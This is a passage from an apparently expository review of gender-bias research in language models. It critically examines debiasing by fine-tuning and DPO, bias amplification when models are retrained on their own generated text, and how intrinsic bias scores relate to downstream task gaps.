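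The template-trained systems had learned roughly this rule. The second person's gender matched the pronoun more often than before, by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. It even matched more often than the gender of the person the pronoun referred to. The template has only one person the pronoun can describe, so no training example discourages the rule.

To correct this, Saunders and colleagues wrote training sentences with two people of different genders and put a gender tag after each profession. They also put a tag after the developer in test sentences like the one above. Accuracy was then 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, and the second person's gender hardly changed. But without tags in the test sentences, accuracy was 57.5% and 47.9%, slightly below that of the untreated systems. The systems could now apply a gender to the right person, but they needed a tag to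 specify which gender. When RoBERTa supplied the tags, accuracy was close to 80% in both languages.

The original gain meant that many more female developers were translated as female in German, but part of it came from a shortcut that creates new errors with the other person in the sentence. The translation systems were small and dated from 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models translate.

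### Stories about Alex and Ava

In *Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs*, Wei, Abdullah and Huang (2025) had the 2024 models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B write their own training examples. Each model wrote pairs of short stories that were almost identical except for the main character's gender, and judged whether the character had acted morally. In one pair, a programmer waits for a team leader who is always late, despite a close deadline. Llama judged the waiting immoral when the programmer was a man named Alex and moral when the programmer was a woman named Ava.

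The researchers kept 5,000 pairs per model in which the two verdicts differed. They asked the same model to combine each pair of verdicts into a neutral explanation that gave both sides. They generated the data once and did not feed a fine-tuned model's output into further rounds.

Wei and colleagues describe the differing verdicts as a sign of the model's own bias, but they instructed the models to give the male and female characters different verdicts. The stories are therefore poor evidence of how often the models would do this unprompted. The tests before and after training don't have this problem.

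The researchers trained each model in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used a story as the input and the neutral explanation as the correct answer. Preference optimisation instead uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Here the neutral explanation was the better answer and the one-sided verdict the worse. The method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, lowers

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the better answer − change in log-probability of the worse answer])

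where both changes are relative to the model before training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 1.0, controls how strongly the model responds. The loss falls whenever the better answer gains ground on the worse one. That can happen even if both become less probable, as long as the worse one drops further. Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, had already used the method to make models favour less biased text about gender, race and religion.

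### Results on pronouns

The stories contain no pronoun puzzles, so WinoBias tests whether the training carries over to a different task. The table gives F1 on the harder Type 1 sentences, where grammar doesn't settle the answer, and the difference between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences for both types. The last column counts the story pairs, out of 908, in which the model judged the man and the woman differently on a separate moral-judgment test. In the "Swapped verdicts" comparison, each story appeared once with its own verdict and once with the verdict on the other character.

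| Model and training | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 1 difference | Type 2 difference | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untreated | 72.1 | 30.8 | 41.3 | 19.0 | 136 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.2 | 38.6 | 22.6 | 6.9 | 61 |
| DPO | 63.1 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 15.5 | 145 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 57.4 | 39.0 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 76 |
| Swapped verdicts | 53.3 | 42.6 | 10.7 | 8.4 | 73 |
| Mistral, untreated | 52.4 | 31.9 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 80 |
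| Fine-tuning | 49.4 | 41.4 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 71 |
| DPO | 50.8 | 37.2 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 77 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 32.7 | 29.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Swapped verdicts | 28.3 | 23.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 77 |

Fine-tuning cut the gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical scores on Type 1 sentences by 45% in Llama and 61% in Mistral. More than half of Llama's reduction came from a lower score on pro-stereotypical sentences. Three quarters of Mistral's came from a higher score on anti-stereotypical sentences, which is the better way to close the gap. On Type 2 sentences, both models improved on both pro- and anti-stereotypical examples. Llama's anti-stereotypical score rose from 72.8 to 89.9 and its pro-stereotypical score from 91.8 to 96.8. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to gender, because reducing bias alone wouldn't be expected to raise pro-stereotypical scores.

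Mistral's smallest Type 1 difference, 3.0, came after fine-tuning and DPO together, but it is the model's least useful result because the model did worse on both kinds of sentence than before any training. Picking one of the two occupations at random would score about 50, so something other than bias must have gone wrong. The test asks the model to copy the sentence with square brackets around the right occupation, and the model may have stopped following that instruction.

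Wei and colleagues prefer their neutral explanations to swapped verdicts because the overall F1 is higher. For Llama, though, swapped verdicts narrowed the gap on Type 1 sentences more and gave the highest anti-stereotypical score.

The researchers tried training on 125 to 5,000 pairs and generally chose the amount by bias scores on WinoBias's validation sentences, a separate part of the same benchmark, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on an unrelated test. With 1,000 pairs, the sum of Llama's two differences on those sentences fell from 53.7 to 34.3, but with 5,000 it fell only to 46.8. For DPO they chose 500 pairs, which gave a sum of 37.3, compared with 50.6 for 250 pairs and 56.4 for 1,000, which is higher than without training. All the results for 500 pairs are identical for Llama and Mistral, probably because of a copying mistake, so the choice of 500 for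 Llama may rest on another model's numbers.

### Results on moral judgments

The moral-judgment test, GenMO, comes from *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024). It closely resembles the training data, with short paired stories, a man in one and a woman in the other, and a question about whether the action is moral. A reduction in bias on GenMO is therefore much weaker evidence of a general change than a reduction on WinoBias.

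Llama gave different verdicts in 15.0% of the pairs before fine-tuning and 6.7% after. Mistral barely changed, going from 8.8% to 7.8%. Wei and colleagues nevertheless report a large improvement for Mistral on another score, the imbalance between verdicts that favour women and verdicts that favour men, which fell from 0.900 to 0.070. Before fine-tuning, Mistral favoured the woman in 76 pairs and the man in 4. Afterwards it favoured the woman in 33 and the man in 38, so it still treated them unequally in nearly as many pairs but favoured each about equally often.

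DPO had a similar effect on Llama. The imbalance halved, but differing verdicts rose from 136 to 145, and those favouring the man rose from 32 to 54.

Mistral gave no differing verdicts after fine-tuning and DPO together. A model that answers "both" to every question would also achieve this, and the training explanations always present both sides. The researchers checked for this in Llama after fine-tuning and found that 73.4% of the pairs that no longer differed now had a clear verdict of "moral" or "immoral", so vague answers explain only a minority of the improvement. The researchers give no such breakdown for Mistral.

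The same concern applies to BBQ, the question-answering test. Llama's accuracy on gender questions rose from 80.5% to 87.1% and Mistral's from 58.8% to 64.0%. But accuracy rose in all nine categories, and Llama's largest gain was on age, which the stories didn't target. The right answer to many BBQ questions is "unknown", so a model that has learned to avoid taking sides will do better on them whether or not it has become less biased. Separate scores for the ambiguous and the informative questions would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers report only overall accuracy.

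Training also changed scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge with exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama lost 0.6 points after fine-tuning and gained 0.7 after DPO. Mistral lost 2.0 points after fine-tuning and 6.8 after DPO.

### Swapped sentences with more context

To avoid this kind of damage, Parihar and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to produce context-aware rewrites of gender-swapped sentences from news commentary. They discarded the 30% that were most ambiguous to the smaller model and fine-tuned five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 1B, on the rest. The training text doesn't share a template with the tests.

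On StereoSet, where 50 is ideal, BERT's stereotype score fell from 59.95 to 57.75 with the rewritten sentences and to 58.55 with plain swaps. GPT-2's fell from 63.17 to 56.13 with rewriting and to 57.34 with swaps. The difference between the two methods is small, but rewriting better preserved the models' command of language. Plain swapping lowered the share of cases in which BERT preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one from 79.9% to 68.4%, while rewriting lowered it only to 78.7%.

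This also makes the lower stereotype score easier to believe, whereas plain swapping may appear to succeed partly because a weakened model chooses more randomly.

These are intrinsic scores, however. Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on biographies, sentence similarity and inference, and measured the gender gaps. For BERT, rewriting beat plain swapping on similarity but matched it on biographies and inference. For GPT-2, it matched plain swapping on all three. The rewritten sentences preserved more of the model's ability but didn't clearly make it fairer on downstream tasks.

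### Job applicants in Ukrainian

*GBEM-UA* (Buleshnyi, Buleshnyi and colleagues, 2025) tested hiring decisions in Ukrainian, where most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "likar" and "likarka" for a doctor. Like audits of released hiring models, it compared applicants who differ only in gender. GPT-4 supplied relevant and irrelevant experience for 351 professions. One item describes a candidate with experience of surgical operations and asks, "Can he get the position of a surgeon?" Another describes a candidate whose only experience is watching medical dramas.

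The researchers fine-tuned three models on half of the examples for 175 of the professions. The score is the share of pairs in which the answer changes with the candidate's gender. When the women had feminine job titles, fine-tuning lowered the score from 24.6% to 5.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 24.5% to 9.2% for Gemma 2 2B. Telling Llama not to be biased, without fine-tuning, had raised its score to 47.4%.

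Qwen2.5 3B moved in the opposite direction, from 0.1% to 7.9%. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fairness and performance, but the initial 0.1% is weak evidence of fairness. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's F1 was 0.667, which is exactly the score of a model that accepts every candidate when half are suitable (precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5). Such a model treats women and men equally, but it is useless for hiring because it would accept even the fan of medical dramas as a surgeon.

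Better classification may also explain part of the improvement in the other two models. Llama's F1 rose from about 0.65 to 0.90. A model that classifies candidates' suitability unreliably will change its answer easily when any word changes, including a pronoun. The score counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish this instability from a preference for men.

### Familiar test items

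Training and test examples match most closely in the Ukrainian study, where both use the same two-sentence pattern. Buleshnyi and colleagues don't mention holding out any professions for testing. The scores for Llama and Qwen are all multiples of 1/700, which is consistent with a test of about 350 professions with two kinds of experience each. If so, the test covered nearly the whole list, and half of what it covered had appeared in training.

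By a rough calculation, memorising the trained professions can't alone account for the result. After fine-tuning, Llama's answers differed in 35 of the 700 pairs (5%). If the model had memorised the right answers for the 175 trained professions, all 35 would come from the other 350 pairs, a rate of 10% for new professions. Assuming both halves started at the same level, the reduction for new professions would still be 59%, compared with 80% overall.

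The shared pattern is harder to correct for. In every item, the answer depends on whether one phrase matches one job title, and the pronoun is always irrelevant. A model can learn to compare the phrase with the title and ignore everything else, which is correct in this test. But real job applications also include hobbies, career breaks and a writing style, and the training gives the model no practice in ignoring those. Similarly, in the translation study, a rule that was harmless in the template caused errors when the sentence included a second person.

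A fair held-out test would need at least the following:

- Professions, names and sentence patterns that don't occur in the training examples. Removing the shared professions cost the German translation system 7.1 of its 18.2 points.
- A score that a shortcut can't satisfy, for instance one that checks both people in a WinoMT sentence.
- Separate data, preferably from another benchmark, for deciding how long to train and on how many examples.
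- A control model that trains on equally many examples of the same form without the gender balance. For the stories, these could be neutral explanations about men only.

The control matters because practice at a task can shrink a gap by itself, but none of the studies has one for its written or generated examples. For moral judgments, *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) offers a newer test that could supply unfamiliar items. It contains 550 single sentences, each in 27 versions with different genders and pronouns. These would have less in common with the training data of a model trained on stories about Alex and Ava.

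### The reductions side by side

The table shows how far each result is from its ideal value, so lower is always better. The WinoMT figure is the percentage of people given the wrong gender in translation, and the StereoSet figure is the score's distance from 50.

| Model and training set | Test | Likeness to training | Before | After | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
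| English–German translator, 388 sentences | WinoMT errors | Shared professions | 39.9% | 21.7% | −18.2 | −46% |
| Same translator, other professions | WinoMT errors | Little | 39.9% | 28.8% | −11.1 | −28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 story pairs | WinoBias Type 1 difference | Different task | 41.3 | 22.6 | −18.7 | −45% |
| Mistral 7B, 5,000 story pairs | WinoBias Type 1 difference | Different task | 20.5 | 8.0 | −12.5 | −61% |
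| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 story pairs | GenMO, different verdicts | Same kind of story | 15.0% | 6.7% | −8.3 | −55% |
| Mistral 7B, 5,000 story pairs | GenMO, different verdicts | Same kind of story | 8.8% | 7.8% | −1.0 | −11% |
| BERT, rewritten news text | StereoSet | Little | 9.95 | 7.75 | −2.2 | −22% |
| GPT-2, rewritten news text | StereoSet | Little | 13.17 | 6.13 | −7.0 | −53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 175 professions | Ukrainian hiring, changed answers | Same template | 24.57% | 5.00% | −19.6 | −80% |
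| Gemma 2 2B, 175 professions | Ukrainian hiring, changed answers | Same template | 24.48% | 9.24% | −15.2 | −62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 175 professions | Ukrainian hiring, changed answers | Same template | 0.14% | 7.86% | +7.7 | Not meaningful |

Only the two WinoMT rows can be compared directly, because they share a starting model, a test and the same number of training sentences. The WinoBias rows share a test, but the models started at very different levels of bias and trained on different amounts of data. The StereoSet rows are intrinsic scores, so they don't belong in a ranking of downstream results. Rows from different tests can't be compared even when their percentages are similar. The translator's 46% is a fall in mistakes about women and men combined, while Llama's 45% is a fall in the difference between two F1 scores. More than half of Llama's fall came from one of those scores getting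 worse.

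## Experiments with data generated over several rounds

The generated stories and sentences in the previous section came from a single round. Developers can also reuse a model's output, either by prompting the model with its own examples to get more or by training it on text it wrote and then having it write again. Over several rounds, a slight stereotype could grow, fade or stay the same.

A simple calculation shows how it could grow. A model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly it favours the likelier words. For a choice between "she" and "he",

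odds of "she" in the generated text = (odds of "she" in the model)^(1/T)

Suppose 80% of the nurses in the training text are women, odds of 4 to 1, and the model has learned this exactly. At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the generated text has the same odds. At T = 0.9, the odds rise to about 4.7 to 1, or 82% women. If each new model is trained on the previous model's text and generates at the same temperature, the share reaches 91% after five rounds. *Data Feedback Loops* gives a more general version of this condition in its theoretical analysis, closely linking how much bias grows to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

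Bias grows this way only if the model is trained on its own output. Prompting alone doesn't change the model's probabilities, so bias can then build up only through the content of the prompts.

### From 50 instructions to 6,250

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) studied repeated prompting. They gave 50 seed instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from 2024. The model wrote five new instructions from each seed, then repeated this with each round's output, producing 250 instructions in the first round, 1,250 in the second and 6,250 in the third.

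The seeds came from 12 occupations associated with women, 12 associated with men and 20 neutral prompts. By varying the mix, the researchers created sets with low, medium and high initial bias (target levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6). They expanded each set in four ways:

- Plain generation: no changes.
- Gender-swapped variants: pair each gendered prompt with its opposite, for example by adding "male nurse" or "female engineer".
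- Filtering: remove strongly stereotyped instructions.
- Size control: add neutral instructions until the set is as large as the one with swapped variants.

They used three bias scores. The simplest looks for gendered pronouns next to occupations:

rule-based bias = stereotypical pairs / all gendered instructions

For the other two, a separate small model turned each instruction into a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors of the male-associated seeds and of the female-associated seeds to get two reference points. An instruction counts as biased if it is clearly closer to one of them:

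|similarity to male reference − similarity to female reference| > 0.35

The embedding bias is the share of instructions that meet this condition. For the score they call downstream bias, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the vector whether an instruction is associated with men or women:

downstream bias = |p(male) − p(female)|

| Strategy | Low initial bias | Medium | High | Average |
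|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped variants | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filtering | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Size control | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Adding swapped variants cut the downstream score by 98.8% when initial bias was low and by 91% on average, but it also produced the highest embedding bias of the four strategies. Kattamuri and colleagues call this a paradox. In their account, swapping creates two distant but equally large clusters of instructions, one for each gender. The distance between the clusters raises the embedding score, while the downstream score falls because neither gender dominates.

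### Checking the 91% reduction

The 91% figure is the reduction in the average score, from 0.207 to 0.018. The three separate reductions are 98.8%, 93.6% and 31.6%, with a mean of about 75%. The 91% figure is weighted towards the low-bias set, which started with by far the largest score and accounts for about three quarters of the total fall.

For the most stereotyped seeds, where a remedy matters most, the score fell only from 0.057 to 0.039. This drop may be noise, because the size control, which added only neutral instructions, raised the same score from 0.057 to 0.108, a change almost three times as large.

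A bigger problem is that the score comes from a small classifier trained to predict gender from vectors, which is closer to a probe than a downstream task. Kattamuri and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on any of the four datasets or test one on a task such as screening applicants. The result therefore describes the generated instructions but doesn't show how a model trained on them would behave.

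The formula also doesn't specify how to combine results across thousands of instructions. Suppose half of the instructions are about men and half about women, and the classifier is 95% sure of the right answer for each. If the researchers take the absolute difference for each instruction and then average, the score is 0.90. If they average the probabilities first, each gender gets 0.50 and the score is 0. So two well-separated clusters of equal size can score 0.005 only with the second method.

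With that method, however, the score mostly reflects the number of instructions for each gender. Over its training data, the average probability a standard logistic regression assigns to a class equals that class's share of the data. A score of 0.424 would then mean that about 71% of the instructions belonged to one gender and 29% to the other. Adding an opposite for every gendered prompt would bring the score close to zero almost by definition, regardless of how the instructions described nurses or engineers.

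This reading would also explain why, without any remedy, the score is lowest (0.057) for the most stereotyped seeds and highest (0.424) for the least stereotyped. A set with many gendered seeds can contain similar numbers for women and men, while in a set with only a few, one gender can easily outnumber the other by chance. Because the score falls as the seeds become more stereotyped, it can't be a good measure of stereotyping.

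### A weak paradox

The rise in embedding bias may not be real either. Kattamuri and colleagues ran a permutation test, which reshuffles results between two strategies to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed. Comparing swapped variants with plain generation gave a p-value of 0.80, so there is no reliable difference in embedding bias and little need for the cluster explanation. They report no such test for the downstream score.

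If the difference is real, it could come from the instructions' topics rather than from gender bias. The reference points come from seeds about occupations, so an instruction about hospital wards is close to the female reference point because of its topic. An instruction about a male nurse is also about nursing, so adding it could raise the share of "biased" instructions even though it goes against the stereotype.

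The same doubt applies to the paper's other main finding, that repeated prompting moves bias towards a stable level instead of increasing it. Under plain generation, embedding bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 for the low-bias seeds, but fell from 0.180 to 0.134 for the medium-bias seeds and from 0.273 to 0.203 for the high-bias seeds. Kattamuri and colleagues put the model's natural level at 0.11 to 0.13, but the high-bias set was still well above that after three rounds. The 36% increase for the low-bias seeds is also weak evidence, because a starting value of 0.080 means that only four of the 50 seed instructions were counted as biased. If five had been, the increase would have been 9%.

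Embedding bias might have fallen only because the instructions drifted away from the original occupations as the model wrote new instructions from old ones. The rule-based bias score, which is calculated from the words themselves, rose by 71% for the low-bias seeds and 24% for the medium ones, and stayed level for the high-bias ones.

### A model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model that is tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. In round 0, they trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, balanced across the 28 occupations but not between women and men. The model then wrote new biographies, which replaced the human-written ones in the next round of training.

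The researchers generated text in two ways. For seeded text, they gave the model the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and had it write the rest, so on average about half of each biography was synthetic. For few-shot text, they showed the model three real biographies and asked it to write a new one for a given occupation. They used a temperature of 0.9 for both methods.

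They also trained the model in two ways. In recursive training, each round continues from the previous round's model, so changes to the parameters accumulate. In iterative training, the previous round's model generates the new text, but training restarts from the same earlier model each time, so any bias can pass between rounds only through the text. As a control, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies.

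After each round, the researchers tested the model on about 19,600 held-out human biographies. For each biography, the model chose between the correct occupation and a fixed alternative, such as "paralegal" for an attorney. Their equal-opportunity gap is the square root of the average squared true positive rate gap, in percentage points. They also tracked MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. Each table cell shows the gap, then the MMLU score.

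| Round | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, recursive | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.3 | 15.84 / 42.0 | 17.51 / 42.2 | 16.36 / 40.6 | 16.39 / 41.5 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.2 | 15.37 / 39.5 | 17.40 / 40.3 | 18.82 / 38.8 | 16.44 / 40.7 |
| 3 | 12.44 / 36.3 | 15.90 / 35.5 | 14.15 / 39.9 | 15.64 / 29.2 | 18.15 / 39.8 |
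| 4 | 12.57 / 34.6 | 20.37 / 33.8 | 18.34 / 39.3 | 13.93 / 26.9 | 19.66 / 39.4 |
| 5 | | 19.38 / 32.1 | 17.92 / 39.1 | 13.45 / 24.6 | 18.90 / 37.3 |

With seeded text and recursive training, the gap rose 47%, from 13.18 to 19.38. The control is the best evidence that the synthetic text caused this increase. Four more passes over the human biographies left the gap slightly below its starting value, while all 20 models trained on synthetic text had a larger gap than the round 0 model. Those 20 models aren't independent, however, since each depends on the one before it.

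### Whether bias rises first

Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern "fairness collapse" and argue that bias grows before a model's abilities visibly decline. If so, a developer who monitors only quality would not notice the bias until it had already grown.

Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. In the seeded recursive runs, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap grew. But the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text. A model's own writing is easier for it to predict than human writing, so perplexity can improve while the model gets worse. It also improved in the control, to 12.01, as the model trained on the same biographies repeatedly.

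An experiment with GPT-2, a 2019 model, shows that perplexity can be misleading. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the model on its own news articles for ten rounds. By the end, its articles were repetitive and largely incoherent, even though perplexity had improved throughout.

MMLU is a better guide to ability. In the seeded recursive runs it fell from 42.14 to 32.08, losing almost 60% of the model's lead over guessing. The timing only partly supports the claim. In round 1, the gap grew by 2.7 points and MMLU hardly changed. The gap then stayed level for two rounds while MMLU dropped by more than six points, and the largest increase in the gap came after that.

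The control shows that synthetic text did not cause most of this decline. MMLU was 34.57 after five passes over human biographies and 33.82 after the same amount of training in the seeded recursive runs. Repeated training on short biographies apparently reduces general knowledge whether the text is human or synthetic. The gap at that point, however, was 12.57 with human text and 20.37 with synthetic text.

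The iterative runs are stronger evidence than the recursive ones because, with few-shot text, the model became more biased without becoming much less capable. By round 4 the gap had reached 19.66, while accuracy on the occupation task had risen from 80.1% to 83.4% and MMLU was still at 39.4. With seeded text, most of the increase in the gap came in round 1, so a single round of training on generated text may be enough to widen it.

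The gap can also fall while the model gets worse. In the few-shot recursive runs, it rose to 18.82 in round 2 and then dropped to 13.45 in round 5, almost where it began. By then, MMLU accuracy was at chance level and accuracy on the occupation task had fallen to 71.7%. The gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points to almost zero over the last three rounds. The model had largely broken down, but a reader who saw only the gaps in rounds 2 and 5 would conclude that three more rounds of synthetic text had reduced bias by 29%.

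### Two occupations and a single run

Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps that make up the seeded recursive score. After round 0, the model recognised male attorneys 20.5 percentage points more often than female ones, and by round 5 the difference was 49 points. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43. Without these two occupations, the overall gap would have risen from about 13.0 to 15.6. Both changes match gender stereotypes, but the model had to tell attorneys from paralegals and nurses from physicians, and other pairings could have produced different gaps.

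The gender gap changed erratically for some occupations. For physicians, it was 5 points in round 3, 44 in round 4 and 12 in round 5. For interior designers, women's advantage went from 30 points to 49 and then to 21. In the iterative seeded runs, the overall gap fell by more than three points in round 3 and rose by more than four in round 4. Proskurina and colleagues give one result per round and no range over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of any single change is noise.

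The intrinsic measures give conflicting results. Over the five seeded recursive rounds, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.81% to 55.63%, closer to the ideal of 50%. The percentages fit a test of 320 gender pairs, in which case the improvement amounts to seven pairs and could easily be chance. But the probability differences between the paired sentences grew from 2.93 to 4.05. On SoFA, another test of stereotyped statements, the bias score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020.

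Proskurina and colleagues interpret the rising probability scores as further evidence of amplification. The control contradicts this for the biographies. The average difference in how well the model predicted women's and men's biographies widened from −0.093 to −0.106 with synthetic text, but it also widened to −0.103 with human text alone. Proskurina and colleagues did not report CrowS-Pairs or SoFA results for the control, so the increases on those tests may also come from repeated training rather than the synthetic text.

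### Whether the pattern extends further

Tests of other traits suggest that results from a single run should be treated with caution. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave newer models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then repeatedly trained them on their own output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. Training on free-form documents strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. The researchers also repeated some of the cases in which chat training had strengthened a trait, changing only the random seeds for the later rounds. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts and superstitious optimism in none.

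None of these traits was a gender stereotype. Roe and colleagues also counted only increases of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have missed a smaller but steady rise. They did find reliable growth in one setting, where preference training always continued from the latest model. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this growth. This fits the idea that changes to the parameters can accumulate, although in the biography experiments the gap also widened when training restarted.

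The direction of change also depends on what researchers measure. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained models repeatedly on news articles or maths solutions. To imitate users leaving a service that works badly for them, they reduced the share of prompts from a disadvantaged group in each round. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right-leaning articles rose from 56% to 71% over three rounds of continued training on its own text. With real text and the same shift in prompts, it rose only to 60%. On maths, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. Similarly, the gap in the few-shot biographies closed as the model failed.

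*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* provides some evidence on gender from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on real biographies and ones it had written from biased prompts, the model became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. In hiring recommendations, the effect grew over several rounds and eventually harmed the majority group too. Because the prompts were designed to produce biased text, these results show how training on stereotyped text affects a model, but not how stereotyped the model's text would be without such prompts.

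### Generated data as a cause and a remedy

Proskurina and colleagues found that training on generated biographies widened the gender gap of one small model, even though nobody had asked for stereotypes and part of each seeded biography was human writing. They did not balance the genders in their generated text. Balancing is easy, as the swapped instructions of Kattamuri and colleagues show, but they trained no language model on the balanced text. So neither study shows that balancing would keep the gap from growing.

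Mixing in real text is the usual protection against a decline in quality, and in the GPT-2 experiment it sometimes reduced bias too. When Wang and colleagues started from equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and kept 10% real articles in every round, 42% of the output was right-leaning after ten rounds. Without real articles, the share had peaked at 68%. But when all the original articles were centrist, keeping some of them did not help, and the centrist share grew from 73% to 88%. Real text pulls a model back towards whatever that text contains, which in Bias in Bios includes far more female than male nurses.

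Another option is to select from the generated text. Wang, Cai and colleagues had the model write four answers to each prompt, scored them for quality and for similarity to the real text, and took more examples from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this limited the growth of bias more than the four other methods they tried. The method needs real text for comparison, though, and they didn't test it on gender bias.

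The missing experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would add a gender-swapped copy of every generated biography in each round, train on both, and test the model on real biographies. A second model would train on the same number of generated biographies without the swaps, and a third on human text only. Training each model with several random seeds and reporting accuracy separately for women and men could show whether swapping prevents the increase or only makes the training set look balanced.

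## Studies that correlate intrinsic and downstream measures

To find out whether intrinsic measures predict how a model treats women and men on a task, researchers score many models, or many versions of one model, on both kinds of measure and check whether the scores rise and fall together. The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = average of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

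Here x is the intrinsic score and y is the downstream score. An r of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they all lie on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. r² is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Small samples often produce high correlations by chance. With five models, r has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is 0.71 with eight models, 0.46 with 19 and 0.29 with 45.

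It also matters what each data point represents. In some studies it is a model, in others an altered version of one model, and in the study with the highest correlations an occupation. All the models studied date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

### Word embeddings made more and less biased

The later studies all respond to one by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who trained static word embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. Static embeddings are an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. FastText builds a word's numbers partly from fragments of the word, some of which "childish" shares with "child".

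To get embeddings with many levels of bias, the researchers both reduced and increased it, in two ways:

- Before training: they removed some sentences from the text. Dropping sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces bias, and dropping ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
- After training: they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to move "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper", or the reverse.

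The researchers avoided methods that only subtract a gender direction from the embedding, because these leave most words with the same neighbours and so could lower the intrinsic score without affecting results on the downstream task.

The intrinsic measure was WEAT, the word association test. For each embedding, the researchers trained a system for coreference or hate speech detection, keeping the embedding fixed, and measured gaps in precision and recall. They tested coreference on WinoBias. For hate speech in English, they labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. If recall is lower for tweets about women, the system misses more abuse of women, and if precision is lower, it removes more harmless tweets about them.

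The team also tested hate speech detection in Spanish, which required a new version of WEAT. An earlier translation compared science words with art words, but most of the nouns on both lists, such as "ciencia" and "novela", are grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together in an embedding, which distorts the score. The team replaced many of the nouns with words that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

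Across hundreds of trained systems, they found no correlation that held in all conditions:

- English coreference: the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText.
- English hate speech: there was no overall correlation. For recall, it was moderately positive when they had altered the finished embedding and moderately negative when they had altered the training text, so the two cancelled out.
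- Spanish hate speech against women: no condition gave a positive correlation, and one gave a moderately negative one.
- Spanish hate speech against migrants: a positive correlation appeared in a single narrow condition and was probably noise.

The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the gender gap in downstream performance. Before any change to the embeddings' bias, English hate speech detectors built on fastText had 10 points higher precision for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while detectors built on word2vec had 4 points lower precision for tweets aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works.

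### Matching the words

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) objected that the intrinsic and downstream measures had often captured different biases. One of the WEAT tests compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. An embedding could link mathematics with men without linking physicians with men.

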